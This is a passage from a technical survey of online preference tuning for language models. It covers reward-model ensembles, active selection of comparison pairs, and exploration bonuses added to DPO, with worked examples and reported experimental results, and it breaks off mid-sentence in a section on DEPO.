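Even a good reward model can have a bias that online training magnifies. In Lanchantin and colleagues' instruction-following runs, responses grew longer because the reward model favoured length. The researchers therefore chose the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted reward. Online tuning on conversations alone also reduced the model's Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both conversations and mathematics raised it to 57.3% and kept the gains in instruction following. Teams that often refresh their data therefore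 need to test abilities that the reward model does not measure.

### Fixed data by choice

Published recipes for open models, such as the one for Olmo 3, still include fixed preference data. A fixed set is easier to inspect and reuse, and developers can generate all the responses before training begins.

*OffSeeker* (2026) describes how to train an agent for research tasks, where online training is expensive because each response is a complete attempt at a task. The developers fine-tuned the agent on demonstrations, then had it make several attempts at each task. They scored the attempts, paired each of the two best with each of the two worst, and kept only the pairs in which the preferred attempt scored higher. This gave about 21,000 pairs for ordinary offline DPO.

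The recipe follows the advice suggested by Tang and colleagues' tests, because both sides of every pair come from the model that DPO will tune. A team that can already score attempts could next sample a few hundred from the tuned agent with little effort. If the agent now makes kinds of attempt that the first set lacks, and the scores still separate good ones from bad, a second batch is probably worth collecting.

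## Choosing which responses to have compared

A team learns little from most pairs drawn at random from the current model. In the running example, 81% of pairs from the reference model compare the bland response, A, with itself. Generating responses usually costs much less than having people judge them, so a team can generate many for each prompt and pay for a judgement of only one pair. The excellent response, C, appears about 2% of the time in two samples and 15% of the time in sixteen. Sixteen samples also contain at least two different responses 81% of the time. The team then needs a rule for choosing which pair to have judged.

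### Uncertainty that more judgements would remove

A reward model's prediction that judges are equally likely to prefer either response can have two causes. Judges may be divided, for example over two equally good wordings, and further comparisons will not change that. Statisticians call this *aleatoric* uncertainty. Or the model may have too little data about the pair, in which case more comparisons would move its prediction away from 50%. This is *epistemic* uncertainty. A single reward model gives the same output in both cases, so choosing pairs it rates near 50% can select pairs for which more comparisons won't help.

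An ensemble of reward models can separate them. Suppose a team fits four reward models to the same comparisons, and they make these predictions:

| Pair | Chance that the first response wins, by member | Average | Variance | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of B | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| B against A | 73%, 73%, 73%, 73% | 73% | 0 | 0 bits |
| C against B | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |

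The last column measures how much one judgement should reveal about which member is right. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions, which for C against B is 1 − 0.47. If the judge picks C, the two members that gave it 90% become nine times as credible as the other two, and the weighted prediction rises from 50% to 82%. A judgement between the two wordings of B doesn't change any member's credibility, because all four gave the result the same probability. Disagreement between members is therefore a reason to request a judgement here, whereas a cautious learner treats it as a reason to lower a reward.

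Some methods also filter out pairs on which judges seem to be divided. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) drops a pair if the average entropy of the members' predictions is above 0.6 nats, which corresponds to predictions between about 29% and 71%. This would remove the pair of two wordings of B but keep C against B, since each member is confident about that pair. The filter could wrongly drop pairs early in training, when all the members may predict about 50% because they have seen little data.

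### Double Thompson sampling

Training many full-size reward models would take a lot of compute. An *epistemic neural network* produces a range of predictions with less compute. It takes an extra input z, so that the reward becomes r(x, y | z), and changing z gives different plausible rewards for the same response. In the simplest version, z is the index of an ensemble member, and all the members share one language model.

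In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) built such a network from ten small networks on top of a frozen Gemini Nano model. Each small network started from different random weights, and a penalty kept it close to those weights, so the networks kept differing where the data did not make them agree. The ensemble predicted single labels about as well as an ordinary reward model but was much better at predicting labels jointly. For C against B in the table, a single model that predicts 50% implies that two independent judgements will agree half the time. The ensemble implies 82% agreement, because each member gives one of the two responses a 90% chance of winning.

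*Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933, chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given what the learner knows. *Double* Thompson sampling applies this to pairs. It draws an ensemble member at random and takes the response that this member scores highest, then draws members again until one gives a different top response. Suppose that three members score five responses as follows, where D and E are both gibberish:

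| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| C | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| D | −4 | −1 | −4 |
| E | −1 | −4 | −1 |

Members 1 and 2 score C highest and member 3 scores B highest, so double Thompson sampling always compares B with C. Another rule, *infomax*, picks the pair with the greatest variance in the predicted choice. Here it picks D and E, which have a variance of 0.18, compared with 0.04 for B and C. Judging D against E would give the reward model a lot of information, but it would not help find a good response, because every member already scores both below A.

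Dwaracherla and colleagues compared four rules for choosing pairs from 100 responses to each prompt: passive sampling, Boltzmann exploration, infomax and double Thompson sampling. Boltzmann exploration favours responses with a high estimated reward but ignores uncertainty. A larger reward model, built on Gemini Pro and trained on human preferences, simulated the judges by drawing a winner at random according to its predicted probabilities. Two draws for the same pair agreed about 62% of the time on average, as they would if 74% of judges preferred one response and 26% the other.

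The researchers updated the reward model after every 32 judgements but never updated the language model. To test each rule, they had Gemini Nano write 100 responses to each new prompt, used the reward model to pick the best, and measured how often the simulated judge preferred it to an ordinary Nano response. Double Thompson sampling needed only about a tenth of the judgements to reach the level that passive sampling reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept using judgements on responses that were already known to be poor.

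One prompt shows how estimating uncertainty can help. The simulated judge preferred one of two responses 57.5% of the time, and both the Boltzmann learner and the double Thompson learner sometimes predicted the wrong favourite. The double Thompson learner's confidence interval still included the right answer, and this learner eventually corrected its prediction, while the Boltzmann learner did not.

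Because the language model never changed, the reward model could only choose among responses that Gemini Nano already wrote fairly often. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar design, which stopped improving once its reward model had converged. Versions that also trained the language model did better.

### Updating both models after every batch

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tuned a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and updated both it and the reward model throughout. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

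1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. It draws each token from the five most probable, which gives some variety.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs per prompt, 100 ensemble members predict the chance that one response beats the other. The algorithm selects the pair with the greatest variance in these predictions.
3. A simulated judge picks the winner of each selected pair.
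4. The 64 judgements update the main reward model, including the language model it is built on. They then update each ensemble member, with that language model held fixed.
5. The updated reward model scores responses to the same 64 prompts and to 64 new ones, and the policy trains on pairs of these responses.

In symbols, step 2 selects

$$\arg\max_{y,\,y'}\;\mathrm{Var}_z\Big[\sigma\big(r(x,y\mid z)-r(x,y'\mid z)\big)\Big]$$

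where z runs over the 100 members. Each member adds the output of a random network that never changes to the output of one that learns. Where there are judgements to fit, the learning network can compensate for the random one. Elsewhere, the random part remains and keeps the members' predictions apart. All these additions increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

The selection rule is infomax, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in the 2024 experiment. Infomax may work better when the policy also learns, because a policy that has stopped generating gibberish no longer produces pairs like D and E. Asghari and colleagues did not report a run with double Thompson sampling, so their results do not show which rule is better in this setting.

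In one of their examples of the rule, the prompt asked whether a remark about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", so a judgement would show which reading of the remark was preferred.

The policy update is a variant of REINFORCE. For each ordered pair of responses, it moves the policy's parameters in the direction

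$$\Big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

minus a KL penalty. Here p is the reward model's prediction, so the policy learns from the judgements only through the reward model. The penalty keeps the policy near a moving average of its own recent parameters, which slows its drift but does not tie it to the original model.

The small positive constant ε, which Asghari and colleagues call an "affirmative nudge", stops performance from collapsing. Without it, online runs improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and keeping an earlier checkpoint avoided its effects, but both gave worse final results than adding ε.

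Suppose the reward model gives one response an 80% chance of beating another. Without ε, the update pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down, each with weight 0.3. With ε = 0.05 (a value chosen for illustration), the weights become 0.35 for the winner and 0.25 for the loser. This slight net push towards what the policy already writes may limit likelihood displacement, much as an imitation term does in DPO.

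### What the tenfold gain includes

The full algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 judgements to match the win rate that offline tuning reached with 200,000. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback both labelled the training data and evaluated the results. The roughly tenfold reduction in labels is therefore for learning this reward model's preferences, and would carry over to people only as far as their preferences are similar.

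To separate the sources of the gain, Asghari and colleagues compared four ways of tuning:

| Method | Responses come from | Pair sent to the judge | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model | Random | Reward model first, then policy |
| Periodic | A policy renewed every 25,600 judgements | Random | Both models retrained from their starting points each time |
| Online | The current policy | Random, from 16 responses | Both models after every 64 judgements |
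| Information-directed | The current policy | Greatest variance, from 16 responses | Both models after every 64 judgements |

The difference between the last two rows shows the effect of choosing pairs. The reward models in these rows also differ slightly, but the more complex output layers did not improve the other methods. Online tuning with random pairs already did much better than offline tuning, and choosing pairs improved it further. The paper shows each gain only as a gap between win-rate curves, and gives the tenfold figure only for the full algorithm.

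Fresher responses account for only part of the gap between offline and online tuning. Online runs also used the affirmative nudge, and they trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, where offline runs used random pairs. A team that switched to fresh responses without these other changes might gain less. The researchers also tried updating the policy online without a reward model, which worked somewhat better than offline tuning but was not competitive with their main online method.

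The paper's largest figure is a 1,000-fold gain, meaning that the algorithm would need one million labels to match offline tuning on one billion. This is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the following curve to the win rates of each of the two methods:

$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the curve gives a win rate of 50%, and b sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. The experiments used up to 200,000 labels, so the projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times that number.

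The tenfold gain at 20,000 labels was measured, but the 1,000-fold gain at one million depends on curves that nobody has tested at that scale. Small errors in b would change it greatly. Together, these two gains imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for offline tuning. If b were only 1.5 times as large, the same tenfold gain at 20,000 labels would grow to about 70-fold at one million. The formula also assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100% given enough labels. But in the 2024 experiment, every method's win rate appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the reward model's limited capacity.

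### Paid judges and live users

The best pair also depends on who sees it. A paid judge can compare two poor responses if the judgement is useful, but a user of a live product should get two good ones. Liu and colleagues designed their algorithm, SEA, for both cases. It chooses the first response by Thompson sampling. For users, it chooses the second in the same way. For paid judges, it chooses the response whose comparison with the first has the most uncertain outcome. In the example with five responses, both versions compare B with C rather than D with E.

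When Liu and colleagues compared the rules, double Thompson sampling gave the best responses during data collection, and selecting the most uncertain pair gave the worst. But when they measured the quality of the tuned policy, the mixed rule for paid judges did best, followed by selecting the most uncertain pair and then double Thompson sampling. They suggest that two responses of similarly high quality give the policy a weak training signal.

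The main experiments tuned Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with a reward model as the judge. SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many judgements as online tuning with random pairs. It helped with DPO, IPO and SLiC, most of all with DPO. It also outperformed the other methods when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The saving over random pairs is easier to interpret than the tenfold figure, because both methods were online. But SEA also trained its policy on labels from its own ensemble, so not all of the saving came from choosing better pairs.

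### Selecting pairs for DPO

DPO has no separate reward model on which to build an ensemble. Active Preference Learning (APL), a 2024 method by Muldrew and colleagues, uses the policy's own probabilities instead. It picks prompts on which the policy's responses vary most, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. A confident prediction that turns out to be wrong can teach the model a lot. Later in training, however, most confident predictions are right and teach it little. (The version described in *CoAct* (2026) does the reverse and selects pairs whose predicted winner is least certain.)

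Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, measure how new a pair would be to the model. For each pair, they calculate the difference g between the gradients of the two implicit rewards, which is the direction in which a judgement would move the model's parameters. They then select the pair with the largest value of

$$\sqrt{g^{\top}V^{-1}g}$$

where the matrix V adds up the gradient differences of pairs already selected. Suppose that there are only two directions, and nine earlier pairs all had a gradient difference of length 1 along the first. If V starts with 1 in each direction, to keep it invertible, it now has 10 in the first and 1 in the second. A new pair along the first direction scores 0.32, while one along the second scores 1. Zhu and colleagues subtract a similar quantity from the reward when they want caution.

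Real gradients are far too large to store for every pair, so ActiveDPO calculates them only for a small set of added parameters and compresses each to 8,192 numbers. It also scales them to the same magnitude, because short responses tend to have larger gradients and would otherwise be selected more often. Selection still requires a forward and a backward pass through the model for each candidate, so the method makes sense mainly when judgements are expensive.

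In each round of the experiments, the current policy generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the method selected 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs for labelling. Across three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and two tasks, ActiveDPO generally received higher rewards than random selection, APL and another active method. APL did worse than random selection on Llama-2. A reward model both labelled the pairs and produced the final scores, on 100 prompts per task. Lin and colleagues note that the methods tend to perform more alike on larger models and noisy data.

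The best data also depended on the model being tuned. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different demonstrations, then ran DPO on each with the same three sets of comparisons. The set that was best for one copy was worst for the other. A team that reuses comparisons chosen for an earlier model may therefore lose some of the benefit of choosing them.

Choosing pairs for novelty can still produce comparisons whose outcome is already clear. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue for choosing pairs whose winner the model can't yet predict with confidence. An estimated reward difference of 3 ± 2 is enough to identify the winner, while 0.2 ± 0.5 is a narrower interval but includes zero, so a judgement on the second pair is more useful. Their aim is to predict the winner of every pair correctly, which suits a reward model but may not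 suit a policy trained directly on the selected pairs.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that different pairs work better for these two uses. They generated responses to each prompt with 30 open models, used an epistemic neural network to select a pair, and had a large language model judge it. They then used the same data to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives improvements over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1.

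| Selection rule | Policy: average of four benchmarks | Reward model: RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B, no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs the response that one ensemble member scores highest with the response that another scores lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either rule gave better policies than training on 60,000 random pairs. Ordinary double Thompson sampling found good responses, but the two in a pair were often too similar in quality for DPO to learn much from comparing them. Always labelling a large model's response as better than a small model's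 worked best for DPO, mostly because of one benchmark. However, this method produced a poor reward model and did much worse with two other losses.

These results are compatible with the success of infomax in Asghari and colleagues' algorithm, which uses uncertain pairs mainly to train the reward model. Only a quarter of the pairs used to update the policy are uncertain, and the rest have a large gap in estimated reward. A team with a separate reward model can therefore ask the judge about uncertain pairs and train the policy mostly on clear ones. Plain DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs the judge compares, so a large expected gap in quality is a better starting point for choosing them than uncertainty alone.

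### Selecting prompts

Less is known about which prompts to use. Asghari and colleagues use each training prompt once, in random order, and leave prompt selection to future work. Sampling prompts uniformly can waste judgements on those the reward model already handles well. Singhal and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Das and colleagues in which uniform sampling leaves a constant shortfall under practical labelling budgets. Das and colleagues' method, APO, selects prompts with uncertain rewards. BAL-PM, another method covered in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), combines uncertainty with a preference for varied prompts, which should help avoid selecting many near-copies of the same difficult question.

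Singhal and colleagues' method, AERO, uses the ensemble to decide which prompts need a judge. The policy writes 20 responses, and each ensemble member votes for the one it scores highest. In an ensemble of ten, for example, the entropy of the votes would be zero if all members chose the same response and 0.69 if they split evenly between two. In each batch, the method finds the cut-off that best separates low from high entropies and sends only the high-entropy prompts to the judge. For the others, the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about. These labels train the policy but never the ensemble, which would otherwise be trained on its own mistakes.

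With the same number of judgements, AERO reached higher win rates than SEA and online DPO on two models, of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Its advantage over SEA was modest on the smaller model and clearer on the larger. This is encouraging evidence for selecting prompts, but a reward model again supplied both the labels and the win rates. The method could also miss an error that all the members share, because it does not send a prompt to the judge when they all agree. Also sending the judge a small random sample of the low-entropy prompts would help a team find such errors.

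Other evidence suggests that selection can be a poor use of computing. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared an APL-style rule with random selection in online DPO, using models of up to 7 billion parameters and several judges. The rule did not consistently improve win rates. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B had a win rate of 85% with random selection and 66% with APL. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with APL and 9 seconds with random selection.

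APL's clearest benefit was stability. In the harmlessness experiments with Gemma-2B and two of the judges, some runs with random selection collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 to 12 percentage points, but it barely changed with APL. With one of these judges, Llama-3.2-3B lost about 12 points with random selection and 1 with APL. In the other harmlessness experiments, the two methods differed by at most about 3 points.

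Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which was based on the variety of a policy's responses rather than disagreement between reward models. Variety is a poor substitute for disagreement, because a request for a poem has many likely answers even when the model has already learned which kind judges prefer. Their result therefore does not contradict the gains from ensembles, but it makes random selection an essential baseline. A team can test random selection and an ensemble method on the same prompts, with a few hundred judgements each, and adopt the ensemble only if it produces a better policy.

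## Rewarding the model for unfamiliar responses

Choosing pairs carefully helps only when the policy has already written a response worth judging. If the reference model in the running example wrote the excellent response, C, once in a million responses instead of once in a hundred, sixteen samples would almost never contain it, and no rule for choosing pairs would help. A team can instead change the training loss to make the policy more likely to write responses that nobody has judged.

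The usual principle is optimism, which means that the learner treats a response's reward as high when the data leave it uncertain, and tries the response. The resulting judgement either confirms that the response is good or corrects the estimate. There are too many possible responses to estimate the uncertainty of each one separately, so most methods add a single term, an *exploration bonus*, to the DPO loss.

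### One extra term in the DPO loss

XPO, the algorithm that Xie and colleagues propose, repeats three steps:

1. The current policy writes one response to a prompt, and the reference model writes another.
2. A judge picks the better response, and the pair joins all the earlier pairs.
3. The next policy is the one that minimises the following loss over all the pairs so far:

$$\alpha\sum_{i}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;\sum_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-)}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

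The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss, with y₊ as the chosen response and y₋ as the rejected one. The first sum runs over the reference model's responses, ỹ, and α sets its strength. Because probabilities sum to 1, minimising it moves probability from those responses to others. The imitation term that Liu and colleagues derive from pessimism has the opposite sign.

The three policies below come from the earlier example, where the data compare only A with B. All three have the same DPO loss at β = 0.25.

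| Probabilities of A, B, C | Average log π of reference responses | Implied reward of C minus that of A | Implied improvement on the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15, 0.84, 0.01 | −1.75 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 0.08, 0.42, 0.50 | −2.39 | 1.59 | 0.51 |
| 0.015, 0.085, 0.90 | −3.98 | 2.14 | 0.90 |

XPO's term is lowest for the last policy, which has moved furthest from A, the response that the reference model usually gives.

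The last column shows why this counts as optimism. For a given reward, the highest achievable reward minus KL penalty is β log Z(x), which reinforcement learning calls the *value*. DPO's formula for the reward makes r − β log(π/π_ref) equal to this value for every response. Averaging over the reference model's responses gives

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\;=\;-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

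The left side is the policy's improvement over the reference model, as measured by the policy's own implicit rewards. It rises as log π on the right falls. Among policies that fit the judgements equally well, XPO therefore picks the one with the largest improvement by this measure. In the example, the true improvement is 0.78, so the estimate from the last policy's implicit rewards is slightly too high.

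The next round of judgements tests that optimism. The last policy generates C 90% of the time, and C is usually compared with A from the reference model. The policy's implicit rewards predict that C will win 89% of those comparisons. The true rate is 88%, so the new judgements barely change the policy. If C were gibberish with a reward of −4, it would lose 98% of the time, and the DPO loss would soon outweigh the bonus.

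The bonus only lowers the probability of familiar responses, and the model's shared parameters determine which others become more likely. These could be excellent or gibberish. Offline DPO also leaves open which responses gain probability, which causes trouble there, but here a judge evaluates the results. The term can also keep falling as familiar responses become rarer, so α has to be small enough that the judgements influence training more than the bonus does.

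Sampling the second response from the reference model matters because the bonus concerns improvement over that model. If the last policy in the table generated both responses, 81% of the pairs would compare C with itself. When the reference model generates one of them, 81% compare C with A. Xie and colleagues note that sampling both responses from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration when β is small, even if the reference model covers good responses well.

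They prove that after T comparisons the shortfall, leaving out constants and logarithms of T, is at most of order

$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log N}{T}}$$

where R is the range of the rewards, V bounds the policies' implicit rewards and N is the number of candidate policies. C_cov, the *coverability*, measures how well the best possible dataset would cover the candidates. Suppose the candidates always give A, always give B or always give C. A dataset with equal numbers of each response covers all three with a coefficient of 3, whereas the reference model's own data have a coefficient of 100 for C. XPO's guarantee depends on the 3. Without a bonus, online DPO can need a number of comparisons exponential in 1/β, which Xie and colleagues also prove.

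### Three rounds on Llama 3

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had been trained to imitate demonstrations but not tuned on preferences. They ran three rounds, and in each, a preference model judged a large batch of response pairs. The baseline, labelled DPO in the table, was the same pipeline with α = 0. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Round | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, XPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, XPO | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, XPO |
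|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.27 | 22.14 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| 2 | 23.68 | 24.65 | 20.1 | 23.2 | 72.1 | 75.5 |
| 3 | 27.33 | 29.35 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 72.9 | 76.0 |

XPO was slightly behind after one round and ahead after three. We would expect this if exploration hurts performance at first and helps later, but the final leads on the chat benchmarks are only 2.0 and 2.3 points. The researchers warn that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between runs with different random seeds, so chance could explain both leads.

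An existing model with the same starting point was trained without a bonus. Its developers drew eight responses to each prompt and trained on the best and worst. It scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard, which is better than XPO on one benchmark and worse on the other. This method required four times as many generated responses as XPO.

### Which responses to move away from

Two other groups published nearly the same bonus in the same month. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, start from a reward model that should fit the judgements and also give some response a high reward. Substituting DPO's implicit reward leads to their method, SELM, which minimises

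$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\alpha\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

In practice, SELM differs from XPO in its data and reference model. In each round, SELM's policy generates one new response per prompt. A small reward model ranks it with the existing chosen and rejected responses, and training uses the best and worst of the three. The tuned policy then becomes the new reference model, so the bonus in each round moves the policy away from what it generated at the end of the previous round.

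After three rounds with a Zephyr model, SELM scored 24.25 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and iterative DPO scored 22.19. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the scores were 34.67 and 33.17. A very small α gave almost the same results as DPO, and a large α made SELM less effective.

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, use the value itself as the bonus. This creates a problem, because adding 10 to every reward changes no predicted judgement but raises the value by 10, so a learner could collect an unlimited bonus without changing its policy. Their method, VPO, rules this out by requiring the rewards to average zero over the responses of a fixed *calibration policy*, π_cal. The loss then becomes

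$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\;\pm\;\alpha\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

with a plus sign for online tuning and a minus sign for offline tuning. The plus sign moves the policy away from the calibration responses, and the minus sign makes it imitate them, which is pessimism. With the chosen responses as the calibration policy, the offline version is the DPO loss with an imitation term. One formula therefore covers both kinds of caution about missing data, and a team switches between them according to whether it can still collect judgements.

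Cen and colleagues prove that when rewards are linear in known features, VPO learns at the same rates as standard reinforcement learning methods that estimate uncertainty explicitly. They also report better results on summaries and multiple-choice science questions. Xie and colleagues point out that VPO's online guarantee gets exponentially worse as β shrinks, which is when exploration matters most.

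### Counting what the model has tried

All these bonuses use the probability of a response as a sign of its familiarity. But the policy may give a response a low probability because judges have repeatedly rejected it, and a bonus should not bring it back. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, reward the policy for responses that seldom appear in the collected data. Their method, COPO, maximises

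$$-\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right]$$

where N(x, y) is the number of times the response has appeared and λ is a small constant. With λ near zero, a response seen once earns a bonus of about 1, and a response seen 100 times earns 0.1.

Because long responses almost never repeat, COPO estimates the counts with a *coin-flipping network*. Each time a response appears, the method assigns it a new list of random +1s and −1s and trains a small network to predict the list from the language model's internal representation of the response. Since the numbers are random, the network's best prediction is the average of the lists assigned to that response. The mean square of this average is 1 after one appearance and about 1/4 after four, because the numbers partly cancel. The mean square of the prediction therefore estimates 1/N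 after N appearances. Responses with similar representations get similar predictions, so a reworded copy of a familiar response also counts as familiar.

Under a linear reward model, Bai and colleagues prove that an optimistic learner's total shortfall over T rounds grows only in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors, so its average shortfall per round shrinks. In tests that followed SELM's set-up, COPO scored 26.91 on AlpacaEval 2.0 with Zephyr and 35.54 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct after three rounds, which was 2.7 and 0.9 points higher than SELM. The scores for SELM and DPO are identical to those in SELM's paper, which suggests that the comparison reuses them and does not measure variation between runs. As with SELM, the results depended on the strength of the bonus, α. The Llama score was 33.76 at α = 0.01, 35.54 at α = 0.1 and 34.82 at α = 0.5.

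### When one response is far better than another

XPO's guarantee includes the factor e^{2R}, which grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces this factor to the flat ends of the logistic function. Suppose two responses with rewards of 8 and 10 are each compared with a poor response whose reward is 0. The first loses about once in 3,000 comparisons and the second about once in 22,000, so telling them apart this way takes thousands of judgements. When the two are compared directly, the better one wins 88% of the time, and a few dozen judgements are enough.

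The remedy is to compare new responses with increasingly good ones. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, works in intervals. Within an interval, the second response in every pair comes from a fixed policy called the sampler, which is initially the reference model. At the end, the tuned policy becomes the sampler for the next interval. The bonus is the policy's own estimate of how often it would beat the sampler:

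$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}}\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

If the best response is much better than the sampler's, it wins almost every comparison. A policy that learns to win nearly as often must also be better than the sampler by at least a fixed amount of reward. Each interval therefore closes part of the gap, and about R intervals are enough. Reducing the shortfall to ε takes on the order of dR⁷/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features in the preference model. For R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million, while the corresponding factor in XPO's bound, e^{4R}, is about 2 × 10¹⁷.

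Estimating the full bonus requires new responses during each update, which was too slow for Chen and colleagues. Their experiments keep only the part that involves the sampler's response:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}}\!\left[\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

They prove that this does little harm when β is small. Like XPO's term, theirs lowers the probability of responses already sampled, but its effect weakens as a response's implicit reward falls. At an implicit reward of −4, the effect is about a fourteenth as strong as at zero, while XPO's is unchanged.

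After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, SE-POPO scored 40.12 on AlpacaEval 2.0, XPO 38.23 and iterative DPO 36.10. On new prompts like those in training, scored by the training judge, their win rates were much closer, at 73.33%, 73.01% and 72.37%, so the bonus added about one percentage point. Chen and colleagues argue that this second kind of test is more relevant because teams usually train and evaluate with the same judges.

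Part of the benchmark gain may also come from longer answers. SE-POPO's and XPO's responses were about 4% longer than DPO's, and COPO's Zephyr responses grew by 5% in the last round while the length-controlled score fell slightly. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra length to the bonus, which lowers the log-probability of whole responses. Training can easily make a finished response less likely by making the model less likely to stop where that response ended.

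### The partner in the comparison

Li and Yan (2025) prove in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that both common ways of pairing responses can waste exponentially many judgements in a row.

VPO draws both responses from the current policy. In one example, one response has a reward of 1 and two have a reward of 0. The calibration policy mostly gives the good response, so the bonus makes the policy favour the other two, whose rewards relative to the good response are uncertain. The judge then compares those two with each other, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty. With a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays at least 0.5 below the optimum for a number of rounds exponential in 1/β.

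Drawing one response from a fixed reference model, as XPO does, fails in a different case. Suppose the reference model nearly always gives a response with reward 0, and two rare alternatives have rewards of 10 and 8. Both alternatives beat the usual response almost every time, so the learner cannot tell which is better. The proven failure is milder in this case, with a shortfall of at least 0.01 occurring with probability at least 1/64. It is also consistent with XPO's guarantee, which already includes a factor exponential in the reward range. In practice, SELM avoids a fixed reference model by updating it every round.

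Li and Yan's fix is to compare a response from the latest policy with one from the policy just before it, and measure optimism relative to the current policy. In a simplified problem with a finite list of responses, the total shortfall then depends only polynomially on the reward range and the other parameters. The bound grows with the square of the number of possible responses, so it can guide design but is not a usable guarantee for language models.

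An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports moving away from the original model as the source of the second response. They ran iterative DPO without a bonus and changed only that source. By the third round, average reward was −0.02 when both responses came from the latest policy and −2.63 when one came from the original model. (The paper's table swaps these two figures, but its text and main results support this order.) Win rates against the original model differed by less than 2 points. The policy trained against the original model had learned to beat it and then had little left to learn from those comparisons.

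### Using past comparisons to set the bonus

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, combine SE-POPO's estimate of winning with a measure of what earlier comparisons have covered. Their method, DEPO, represents each pair by ψ, the difference between the two responses' internal representations in a frozen language model. The matrix V adds up these differences over past pairs, and the uncertainty about a new pair is

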